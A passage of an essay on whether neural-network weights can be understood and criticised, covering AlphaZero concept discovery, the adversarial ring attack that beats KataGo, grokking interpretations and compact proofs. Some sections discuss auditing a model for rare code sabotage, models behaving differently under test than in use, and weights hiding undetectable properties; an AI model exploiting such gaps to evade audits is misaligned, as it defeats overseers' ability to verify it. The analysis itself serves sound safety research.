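F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²
```

The network's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues then used a program to search for formulas that fit its predictions for five samples of simulated solar systems. The program returned five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the other mass. When they repeated the search with a model that received the true state, the program found Newton's law every time.

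The five formulas show that the network's predictions were not Newtonian, but they don't show that it contained five laws of its own, because the program that produced them always returns some formula, even for numbers that follow no law. The main result is still a serious problem for the "no miracles" argument that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use, because the network predicted new orbits almost perfectly and this success was not evidence that it had found the explanation.

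Experiments with networks trained on the board game Othello suggest that such a network instead learns only as much as its training task requires. These networks nearly always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues then trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to how the orbit network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more related than distant ones. After training, it represented a circular orbit as four fuzzy clusters. A network that can't represent distance accurately is unlikely to find a law that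 depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on plain coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. They used probes to look for Newton's forces and for the measurements of Kepler's ellipses:

| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network with a long memory fits a curve to the whole orbit, while a network given only two positions calculates something like a force. The long-memory network predicted better because it was less sensitive to noise. Training only for accurate prediction would therefore tend to select the network whose method is less like Newton's.

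This supports the view that weights have definite content, and shows that the content need not be what anyone expected. It does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues, because the new orbits were simpler, with the same gravitational strength throughout, and Liu and colleagues used probes to look for forces instead of testing how well the networks performed on new tasks. In their simulation, a planet's position also determines the force on it, so both networks had all the information about forces, in Shannon's sense, from the start. The networks differed in how much of that information a simple probe could use. Liu and colleagues also point out that people have to know what to look for before they can use a probe.

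### Chess ideas that people did not have

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could predict many human chess concepts from its activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. That method can find only concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that people don't have and teach them to people.

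Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they represent it as a list of numbers, v, with one number for each activation in a layer of the network. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it had rejected. They multiplied each activation by the matching number in v, added up the results, and looked for a v that gave the preferred line the higher total at every step. They also kept the numbers in v as small as possible, so that most would be zero and irrelevant activations would not affect the total. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions from games in which a slightly weaker version of it would have moved differently.

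This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages:

- **Can another program learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Concepts had to help it more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
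- **Is it new to people?** They recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if combinations of the former reproduced v more closely. This removed another 27.1%.

Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. The second filter is indirect because it measures how AlphaZero's network responds to human games, and a grandmaster may have ideas that the network doesn't respond to.

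Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
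| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's move weakens the black king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would lose.

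The study had only four participants, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. The results were eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, and the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with a standard error of 0.3, a gain of 0.85 would be hard to attribute to chance.

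The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they checked that random positions from its games helped less. They did no such check with the grandmasters, who may instead have learned to look for strange moves or to imitate AlphaZero's general style. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players of this standard look for strange moves anyway. They could have tested for this by including puzzles based on concepts the grandmasters had not studied.

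If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples, without an interpretation. Schut and colleagues tried to describe one concept in words and admitted that their description might not capture it. People can therefore learn something new from a network that nobody can put into words, which is a difficulty for the view that knowledge has to be a statement. As with the aftershock network, a defender of the instrument view can say that the knowledge began with people, but it is hard to explain where the candidate concepts came from unless AlphaZero already contained something quite specific.

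### Knowing everything the best Go program knows

The grandmasters studied 13 concepts. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, has posed the much harder challenge of knowing everything that the best Go program knows about Go. An auditor who wants to rule something out has a similar problem, because finding some of what a model contains doesn't show that the rest is harmless.

It is unclear whether anyone could meet the challenge. An athlete's instincts are a kind of knowledge, and turning all of them into statements seems hopeless. Filan accepts that the statements would have to cover such instincts, but he would allow ones like "in this situation, that is a good move". He expected the work to take at least ten person-years and did not claim that it would succeed. Allowing such statements may not make the challenge easier to meet, because if Go has no short set of rules, as Lillicrap and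 Kording suspect, the list of statements could be about as long as the weights and no easier to learn.

Deciding what the program knows is also difficult. A program could start each game by training itself from nothing for a million years, so that it knows almost no Go when the game begins and a great deal by its first move. Filan answers that such a program knows different things at different times, and that the challenge is to know whatever it knows at each time. AlphaZero is a milder case, since it also works things out during a game by exploring continuations. A person who had learned everything in its weights might still lose to it because they wouldn't have time to calculate.

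"Know" could also mean having an accurate mental model from which answers are fairly easy to extract. How easy depends on who is extracting them, so this definition is incomplete until it specifies the extractor, as Xu and colleagues do with V. On that reading, Filan is asking for a form of the program's knowledge that people can use as readily as the program does. The chess study gives some idea of how far people are from this, since four of the best players in the world still missed 27 of the 51 puzzles after their lessons.

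## Whether weights can be criticised before they are understood

Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves learned something that nobody could put into words. An auditor might hope to find a network's mistakes in a similar way, without first working out what its weights mean. It is unclear whether this would count as criticism, because Popper describes two ways of eliminating errors, and only one uses language.

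### Errors that nobody states

Popper sums up the growth of knowledge in a formula:

```
P1 → TT → EE → P2
```

P1 is a problem, TT is a tentative theory that might solve it, EE is the elimination of errors by discussion or experiment, and P2 is the new problem that results. He says the formula originally applied to animals as well as people. For example, birds that build on weak branches lose their nests and leave few young, so the habit tends to die out, although no bird describes the mistake.

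In the same paper, Popper says that there is nothing to discuss critically until there is a language that can describe things. An animal's call can show that it is frightened and can make other animals flee. He thinks that only human language can also describe the world, truly or falsely, and be used to argue about the descriptions. This makes mistakes much less dangerous. An animal dies with its false beliefs, but scientists can state a theory, find a contradiction in it and reject it.

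These passages are compatible if criticism is the form error elimination takes once people can state their theories. But uninterpreted weights are not a stated theory. If criticism needs a description, it seems that people can only keep or discard the row "1, 1, −1.5", much as natural selection keeps or discards a bird's habit.

Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, suggest turning a network into statements without interpreting it, by reading it as a collection of general claims, one for each possible input. The nine-number network then amounts to four claims, including "whenever both inputs are on, the right answer is 0". With −2.5 in place of −1.5, this claim becomes "the right answer is 1". Anyone can obtain either claim by running the corresponding network once, and can then criticise it in Popper's full sense.

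But these claims describe only the network's outputs, not how it computes them. The two networks for "exclusive or" amount to the same four claims, so any criticism of the claims applies equally to both. A language model's outputs are already sentences, and people criticise them every day, but criticising the text does not by itself identify what is wrong with the weights.

### Whether training is criticism

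Buchholz and Raidl also argue that training itself resembles the testing of scientific theories. They treat each setting of the weights as a hypothesis and measure its average error on the training examples. If R is that average, h the current hypothesis and h′ the next one, then:

```
h′ falsifies h  if and only if  R(h′) < R(h)
```

This resembles the philosopher Imre Lakatos's refinement of Popper's theory, which held that scientists reject a theory only when they have a better one. Popper advised scientists to replace a rejected hypothesis with the simplest theory that fits the evidence, because simpler theories are easier to refute. Training similarly tends to settle on small weights, many of them close to zero, which Buchholz and Raidl count as a kind of simplicity.

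They point out that scientists look for new observations that might refute a theory, whereas a network usually learns from a fixed set of examples. They add that training follows a rule automatically, whereas designing a good experiment can take imagination.

Two more differences seem at least as important. First, the usual training algorithm uses a few examples to estimate which way to move each weight, then moves it without comparing the old and new weights, even if the error over all the examples goes up. Second, the test uses an average, so one bad answer among a million good ones barely changes R, whereas a single white raven refutes "all ravens are black" if other people can confirm the observation. Training can therefore leave a serious mistake in place indefinitely if the situation that exposes it is rare.

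Training is closer to natural selection than to criticism. It removes errors without anyone stating what they are, and it removes common errors much more thoroughly than rare ones. Engineers specify how to score the network's answers, which defines what counts as a wrong answer but doesn't identify which weights cause it.

### The case for judging behaviour alone

Some philosophers and engineers think people can do all the criticism they need of a network without looking inside it. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She adds that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as decisions that are justified or don't discriminate, and that there may be other ways to get these. For example, an employer could give a hiring network pairs of applications that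 differ only in the applicant's sex. If the decisions differ, the employer has found discrimination without learning how the network works.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that being able to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for deciding whether to trust it, and that interpretability is neither. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients come to trust their pacemakers after checking their own pulse for a while.

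The argument depends on what Shen means by trust. A person trusts a model to fulfil a "trust contract", which specifies a task, the kind of data the model will receive and what counts as success. To judge whether the model will fulfil the contract, the person collects "behavior certificates", each of which pairs some evidence with a conclusion about what the model does. For example, someone might find that a model classifies a photograph correctly but misclassifies a rotated copy, and conclude that it will probably misclassify other rotated photographs.

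Sufficiency then follows almost from the definitions. If trust concerns only what the model does, and a person can run it on any data, that person could in principle answer every question about trust by running it. Shen accepts that this can take enormous effort in practice. Nobody can try more than a minute fraction of a large model's inputs, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough.

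Shen argues that testing is necessary even when we understand a system, by comparing interpretability with theory in other fields. Programmers test code even after reading it, and regulators want trials of a new drug as well as a good account of why it should work. This is sensible advice for complicated systems, but testing is not strictly necessary, as Shen concedes for simple models and contracts. Someone who understands the nine-number network can be certain of all four answers without running it.

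Shen also argues that results in mathematical logic show that some questions about programs can't be answered without running them. But those results concern programs that might run forever, and running such a program may not settle the question either. A network that does a fixed number of multiplications on an input of limited length always finishes, so the results don't apply to it.

Shen thinks interpretability is useful, above all for finding faults. Researchers found that an image classifier relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Someone who knows this can predict, before collecting any new photographs, that the classifier will fail on sauce without a spoon. Interpretability can also help people who can't yet define what they want, such as someone who sees that a model is unfair before working out which definition of fairness it violates. But an explanation may be wrong, and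 Shen cites experiments in which people found it harder to correct a model's mistakes when they could see how it worked.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

Go is a good test of how far people can get without interpretation. KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than any human. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it learned by playing against itself. If training has removed the errors from any network, it should be this one, because its opponent always played to win and each game produced new data.

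Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program purely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones, and learned only from its own moves.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early and so end the game while it was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a handwritten rule about when KataGo could pass, after which the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then repeated the training and got an attacker with a different strategy, which also worked when they removed the rule:

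| Search by KataGo per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 steps | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million steps | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million steps | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take over an hour per move even on powerful home computers.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker makes a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but typically plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

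Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go, but people can copy its strategy. One member of the team, an expert player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

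Wang and colleagues criticised a network that nobody had interpreted. They found an error without using interpretability research, described it in words ("KataGo misjudges rings of its own stones") and gave other people enough detail to confirm it. Their criticism also meets Popper's demand for a description, because KataGo's estimate that it had a 99% chance of winning was a claim about the game, and it turned out to be badly wrong.

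The case also shows that weaknesses may be hard to find. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness. Training the successful attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

### Repairs that did not last

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that searched only 32 steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 steps per move.

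Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair more thoroughly. One was Wu's, which by then had continued for much longer. Another was a contest of nine rounds, in which they alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The third was a new Go program with a different type of network. After each repair, they trained a new attacker:

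| Repair | Search per move | Won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's extra positions, up to December 2023 | 4,096 steps | 65% |
| Wu's extra positions, up to May 2024 | 65,536 steps | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 steps | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 steps | 78% |

All four of these attackers used variants of the ring. The repairs made attacks harder. One attacker beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games when the program searched 512 steps, but in only 4% when the program searched 4,096. Still, no repair made the program as reliable as a person in these positions.

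The nine rounds illustrate Popper's formula working without language. Each round removed an error and produced a new problem. By the end, the program beat all the earlier attackers but still lost to slightly different rings. Tseng and colleagues say people see only subtle differences between these rings and find them about equally easy to defend. They also say a novice is easy to teach how to defend against the attack. One piece of advice, to check whether the opponent can capture the ring, covers every variant. This supports Popper's view that stating an error helps people eliminate it, although people differ from KataGo in many ways besides having language.

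Researchers still don't know what in the network causes the mistake. Wu hypothesises that KataGo learned to count the empty points beside a group by passing the count from stone to stone. This would work when the stones branch like a tree, but in a loop the same points could be counted twice, making a ring in danger look safe. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay by someone who has used the strategy, questions whether this fully explains the mistake, because KataGo can solve simpler problems that involve empty points inside a group.

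Wu also suspected KataGo's use of a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points. To test this, Tseng and colleagues built their new program with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. It lost too, so they conclude that convolution is not the cause, and they now suspect training by self-play. A program that plays only itself may never face an opponent who builds rings. But a transformer might also learn a faulty way of counting, so the experiment does not rule out that part of Wu's hypothesis.

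### What a failed test leaves open

When KataGo loses a game involving a ring-shaped group of stones, the loss refutes the claim that it judges such positions well, but it doesn't show which of its millions of weights caused the error. The nine-number network has the same problem. Changing −1.5 to −2.5 gives the same wrong answer as making the output unit ignore h2, so the answer alone doesn't show which change was made.

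Even someone who knows that h2 is at fault has a choice of repairs. They could change −2.5 back to −1.5, or they could leave it alone and double the two weights before it:

```
h2 = step(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5)
```

This unit is also on only when both inputs are on. So the network may be missing part of the procedure without there being any fact about which number is wrong, and identifying the missing part requires interpreting the weights.

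Scientists face a similar difficulty, which Buchholz and Raidl trace to the physicist Pierre Duhem. An experiment tests a theory together with many other assumptions, such as those about the instruments. If a planet appears in the wrong place, an astronomer can blame either the telescope or the theory of the planet's orbit. But the astronomer can state these assumptions separately and test the telescope on something else. With uninterpreted weights, nobody has a list of separate assumptions to test.

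People can still narrow down the fault if they can examine the network's activations. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few groups differed sharply in layer 26. Wu's extra training had changed the activations in the same places. This suggests where the mistake arises, but nobody has shown what those activations represent.

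How much an auditor needs to know about the cause of a failure depends on the decision. If a company claims that its model never sabotages code, one confirmed case of sabotage refutes the claim, whatever caused it. The cause becomes important when the company returns with a repaired model, because the auditor then has to judge whether the repair fixed the fault or only the cases that exposed it. Wu's first repair of KataGo made it safe against the known attacker but left it open to a slightly different one.

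### What passed tests show

Suppose a model has passed every test so far. Let p be the share of uses on which it fails, and suppose that the tests are independent and come from the same range of situations as its actual use. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as an upper limit the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

```
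(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, p could still be as high as 0.0003, or 300 failures per million uses. A service that answers 100 million questions a day could then fail 30,000 times a day. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, the model would have to pass three million tests.

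If a coding assistant sabotages one program in a million, 10,000 tests would find nothing 99% of the time. That failure rate would be excellent for many products, but it is much less reassuring if the rare failures are the most damaging.

Even this limit depends on the tests resembling actual use. The repaired version of KataGo, for example, won its 50 games against the original attacker, so a statistician could infer that it would lose at most about 6% of further games against that attacker. The inference would have been correct but almost useless, since the retrained attacker won nearly half its games against the same network, even with more search. An opponent who chooses the inputs can pick bad ones however rare they are. The same problem arises without an opponent if a model responds to some difference between tests and ordinary use.

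Instead of sampling, an auditor can search for failures, as Wang and colleagues did. A determined search is a much more severe test, so surviving it is stronger evidence that the network is robust. But a search may find nothing because it was a poor search. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, three intermediate versions of KataGo did quite well against the attackers trained specifically to beat them, but the final attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues think those versions were no more robust than the last version, and that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

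Under standard cryptographic assumptions, weights can have properties that no efficient test can detect.

An auditor can therefore use a model's behaviour alone to refute a claim about it, or to support a claim about how often it fails in ordinary use. Behaviour gives much weaker support for a claim that the model never does something. Interpretation may not do better. Shen argues that insights into how a model works are more useful for exposing failures than for ruling them out, and nobody has yet used such insights to rule out another ring attack on KataGo.

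### Criticising how the weights were made

People can also criticise how the weights were produced. They don't need the missing description for this, because the training procedure is written in readable code and they can often examine the data too. Someone who learns that a hiring network was trained to copy the decisions of prejudiced managers has a good reason to distrust it before running it. Part of Durán's objection to the network that classified faces as criminal was about how it was produced.

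Knowing how a network was designed can occasionally settle a question that tests can't. Shen gives the example of a network built so that the order of its inputs doesn't affect its answer. This property follows from the design, so it holds for every input and any weights training might produce. Such guarantees are valuable but cover only simple properties, and nobody knows how to design a network that cannot write sabotaged code.

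Popper thought that studying how people produce knowledge was much less important than studying the knowledge itself. He compared this to studying a nest. A biologist can ask how the animals built it, or can ask about its materials, its shape and how it suits its surroundings. To ask the second kind of question, the biologist only has to assume that some animal built the nest somehow. Popper also claimed that studying the nest teaches us more about how animals build than studying how they build teaches us about the nest, because science normally works back from effects to causes.

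The Go research mostly supports him. The suspicion that convolution caused the mistake was a reasonable criticism of how people had designed KataGo, since the other programs that lost to the same strategy probably also used convolution. Tseng and colleagues refuted it by building another program and examining how it played. To test their suspicion of self-play in the same way, somebody would have to train a strong program against a wide range of opponents and see whether it still loses its rings.

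A single training run can also produce weights with different faults at different times. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker trained against an early version of KataGo did badly against later versions, and that an attacker trained against the latest version did badly against the early one. An auditor would have read the same description of the training procedure for both versions.

But Popper's ranking assumes that people can examine the product, such as a nest or a published theory. People can read the few lines of code that trained a large network, but they can't read the resulting weights. Evidence about how the network was produced is therefore worth more than Popper allowed, chiefly because it helps people decide what to test. If Go players had asked in 2019 which positions a program that only plays itself might never encounter, they could have started looking for KataGo's weakness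 three years earlier.

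## When an interpretation of weights can be trusted

Popper thought criticism needs a statement, and an interpretation of a network is one. For example, anyone who can run the nine-number network can check the interpretation "The unit h2 detects that both inputs are on." Interpretations of larger networks are harder to check. Researchers have repeatedly published confident interpretations that others later corrected, even for small networks that add whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division.

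### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The model soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, as if it had only memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, it got almost all the unseen pairs right too.

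Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations how it did this. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and represents it by its two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. It then uses formulas from school trigonometry to calculate the coordinates of the sum:

```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
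```

Here w is the angle between one number and the next. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). For 3 + 6 modulo 7, with w = 2π/7, the score is cos(2π(9 − c)/7):

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The highest score is at c = 2, because 9 − 2 = 7 is exactly one full turn.

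With 113 numbers, one circle isn't enough, because the answers on either side of the correct one would score 0.998, so the network uses five circles with different values of w. On one of them, each number is 14/113 of a turn from the next, so an answer that is wrong by 8 is right beside the correct one and scores 0.998. On another, the step is 35/113 of a turn, and the same wrong answer is nearly opposite the correct one and scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from all five circles, and the correct answer gets the highest total.

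The evidence for this account is strong because it passed several tests it could have failed. A formula with only these five values of w explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with the formula reduced the error. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, it did no better than guessing, but removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

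Yip and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the account showed that the network's MLP layer outputs the coordinates of the sum, but still didn't show how the layer calculates them.

### Two procedures for the same task

A second network might add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, whose attention mechanism lets it vary how much each part of the input contributes. In the other, they held attention constant. The standard network used the procedure Nanda and colleagues found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

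The network with fixed attention also placed numbers on circles, but then it did something else, which they call the Pizza. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle, and works out which slice of the circle that point is in. The scores for one circle are:

```
Clock:  cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza:  |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))
```

The extra factor is the distance from the centre to the point halfway between the two inputs. Modulo 7, both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 give 2. The Clock gives the answer 2 a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it a score of 1 for 1 + 1, but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because 3 and 6 are nearly opposite each other and the point halfway between them is close to the centre. The answer 2 still has the highest score, but by a smaller margin.

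The scores can therefore show which procedure a network uses, even when the answers are the same. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Circles appear in the weights of both kinds of network, so finding them doesn't show which procedure a network uses. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted 75%, especially after finding circles.

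Researchers have since argued that the two procedures are more alike than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds in both an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which certain sets of remainders identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Each circle similarly narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only one candidate fits every circle well. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also argues that networks trained on this task tend to arrange their outputs in similar ways.

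These findings don't refute Zhong and colleagues, because two networks can share a plan and carry it out differently. The better description depends on what someone wants to know. Someone asking why networks can add at all may prefer the shared plan, but someone looking for likely mistakes needs to know that the Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

### A dispute about rearrangements

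The numbers modulo 59 form a mathematical group, and so do the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing one rearrangement after another always gives a third. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to predict the third from the first two. They concluded that the networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix (a table of numbers), multiply the two matrices, and read the answer from the product.

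In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and reached a different conclusion. They wrote that they had completely reverse-engineered their networks. On their account, a typical unit tests a condition such as whether the combined rearrangement moves the second object to the fourth place. If it does not, the unit lowers the scores of all the answers that would, so the network finds the right answer by ruling out the others.

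In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both earlier teams described real properties of single units but did not work out how the units combine. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain the step in which the multiplication would have to happen. The pattern that Stander and colleagues found fits many possible weights, including some that would make a network perform badly.

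Wu and colleagues found that the weights contain small sets of points, which both teams had missed. Every rearrangement only shuffles the points within each set. One set has five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. The network needs at least one unit for each ordered pair of points, so this set takes at least 25 units. Another four-dimensional representation of the group needs ten points, and so at least 100 units. This explained why networks learn the five-point representation much more often.

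The dispute also shows a limit of experiments that change a network's activations to see what happens. Stander and colleagues had run such experiments to test their account. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the account could not fit, the results went in the same direction. The experiments' success was therefore only weak evidence for the account, although a failure can be strong evidence against an interpretation.

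### Testing an interpretation by proof

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about its accuracy with less work than running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a test, using small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Wu and colleagues applied it to the dispute about rearrangements. Their program receives a network's weights and an interpretation, and then goes through these steps:

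1. It builds an ideal network that follows the interpretation exactly.
2. For each input, it calculates by how much the ideal network's score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the best wrong answer.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the inputs on which the lead is greater than the possible reduction. The real network must be right on all of them.

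Suppose the ideal network gives the correct answer a score of 10 and the best wrong answer a score of 6, a lead of 4. If the real network's score for the correct answer is at most 2 lower, and its scores for wrong answers are at most 1 higher, the correct answer still wins by at least 1. If the lead could shrink by 5 instead of 3, the program can't guarantee anything about that input.

The program must never overstate the network's accuracy, even when given a false interpretation. A false interpretation usually produces an ideal network very different from the real one, so the guarantee is poor. A good interpretation gives a guarantee close to the network's true accuracy and requires a shorter calculation than trying every input.

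Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects and calculated a guarantee for each:

| Interpretation | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, trying every input | 100% |
| Units rule out answers | 0% |
| Sets of points, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| Sets of points, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% |

Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the proof from sets of points took 0.75 seconds. The difference would be greater for larger groups, because the time for trying every input grows with the cube of the number of rearrangements, while the time for the proof grows with the square of that number.

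The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the failing networks lacked something their account required, such as units for some of the pairs of points. Both earlier teams' descriptions of single units were true of all 100 networks, so checking those descriptions would not have revealed the difference between the networks.

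A poor guarantee is weaker evidence against an interpretation than a good guarantee is for it. People have no automatic way to translate an informal explanation into a proof, so a poor guarantee may reflect a flaw in the translation. Wu and colleagues say that the ruling-out account is partly right even though its guarantee was 0%, and that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a proof.

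Another obstacle, according to Gross and colleagues, is that a real network differs from the ideal one in many small ways that follow no pattern. A proof has to allow for all these errors pushing in the same direction. A hundred errors of 0.1 could add up to 10, although they would typically add up to about 1 if their signs were random. The problem gets worse as errors pass from one step to the next. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens, which would be easier to make but would no longer guarantee anything.

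Compact proofs also need a precise definition of a correct answer. Arithmetic has one, but a property like "never sabotages a user's code" does not, so an auditor would have trouble even stating the theorem to prove.

### Whether there is always an explanation

All this effort assumes that there is a reason to find, but a network might do something striking for no reason that anyone could state, even in principle. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle for such cases, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

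In 2025, Eric Neyman made this idea precise in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on explaining neural networks. The paper's conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are simple programs that turn a string of 0s and 1s into another string of the same length, with a different output for every input. Suppose a circuit takes 30 digits, and no input that ends in ten 0s gives an output that ends in ten 0s. About a million inputs end in ten 0s, and a random output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending that way, so we would expect about 1,000 exceptions if the outputs were random. The probability of finding none would then be a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

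Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. A circuit that changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 turns ten final 0s into ten final 1s. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a reason that a machine can check. More exactly, it says that an efficient checking program exists with these features:

- For every circuit with the property, there is a reasonably short piece of advice that makes the program accept the circuit.
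- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

The 99% figure means that the program can make mistakes. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to the claim that NP = coNP, which most experts think is false. So when the program accepts a piece of advice, an auditor has good reason to expect the property, but not a proof of it.

The conjecture is also only that the advice exists, and finding it might be impossible in practice. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers think people can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient method reveals more than the program's inputs and outputs. Someone could scramble a network's weights in this way. ARC plans to avoid this problem by watching the network during training and recording each structure as it forms. An auditor who received only the finished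 weights could not do that.

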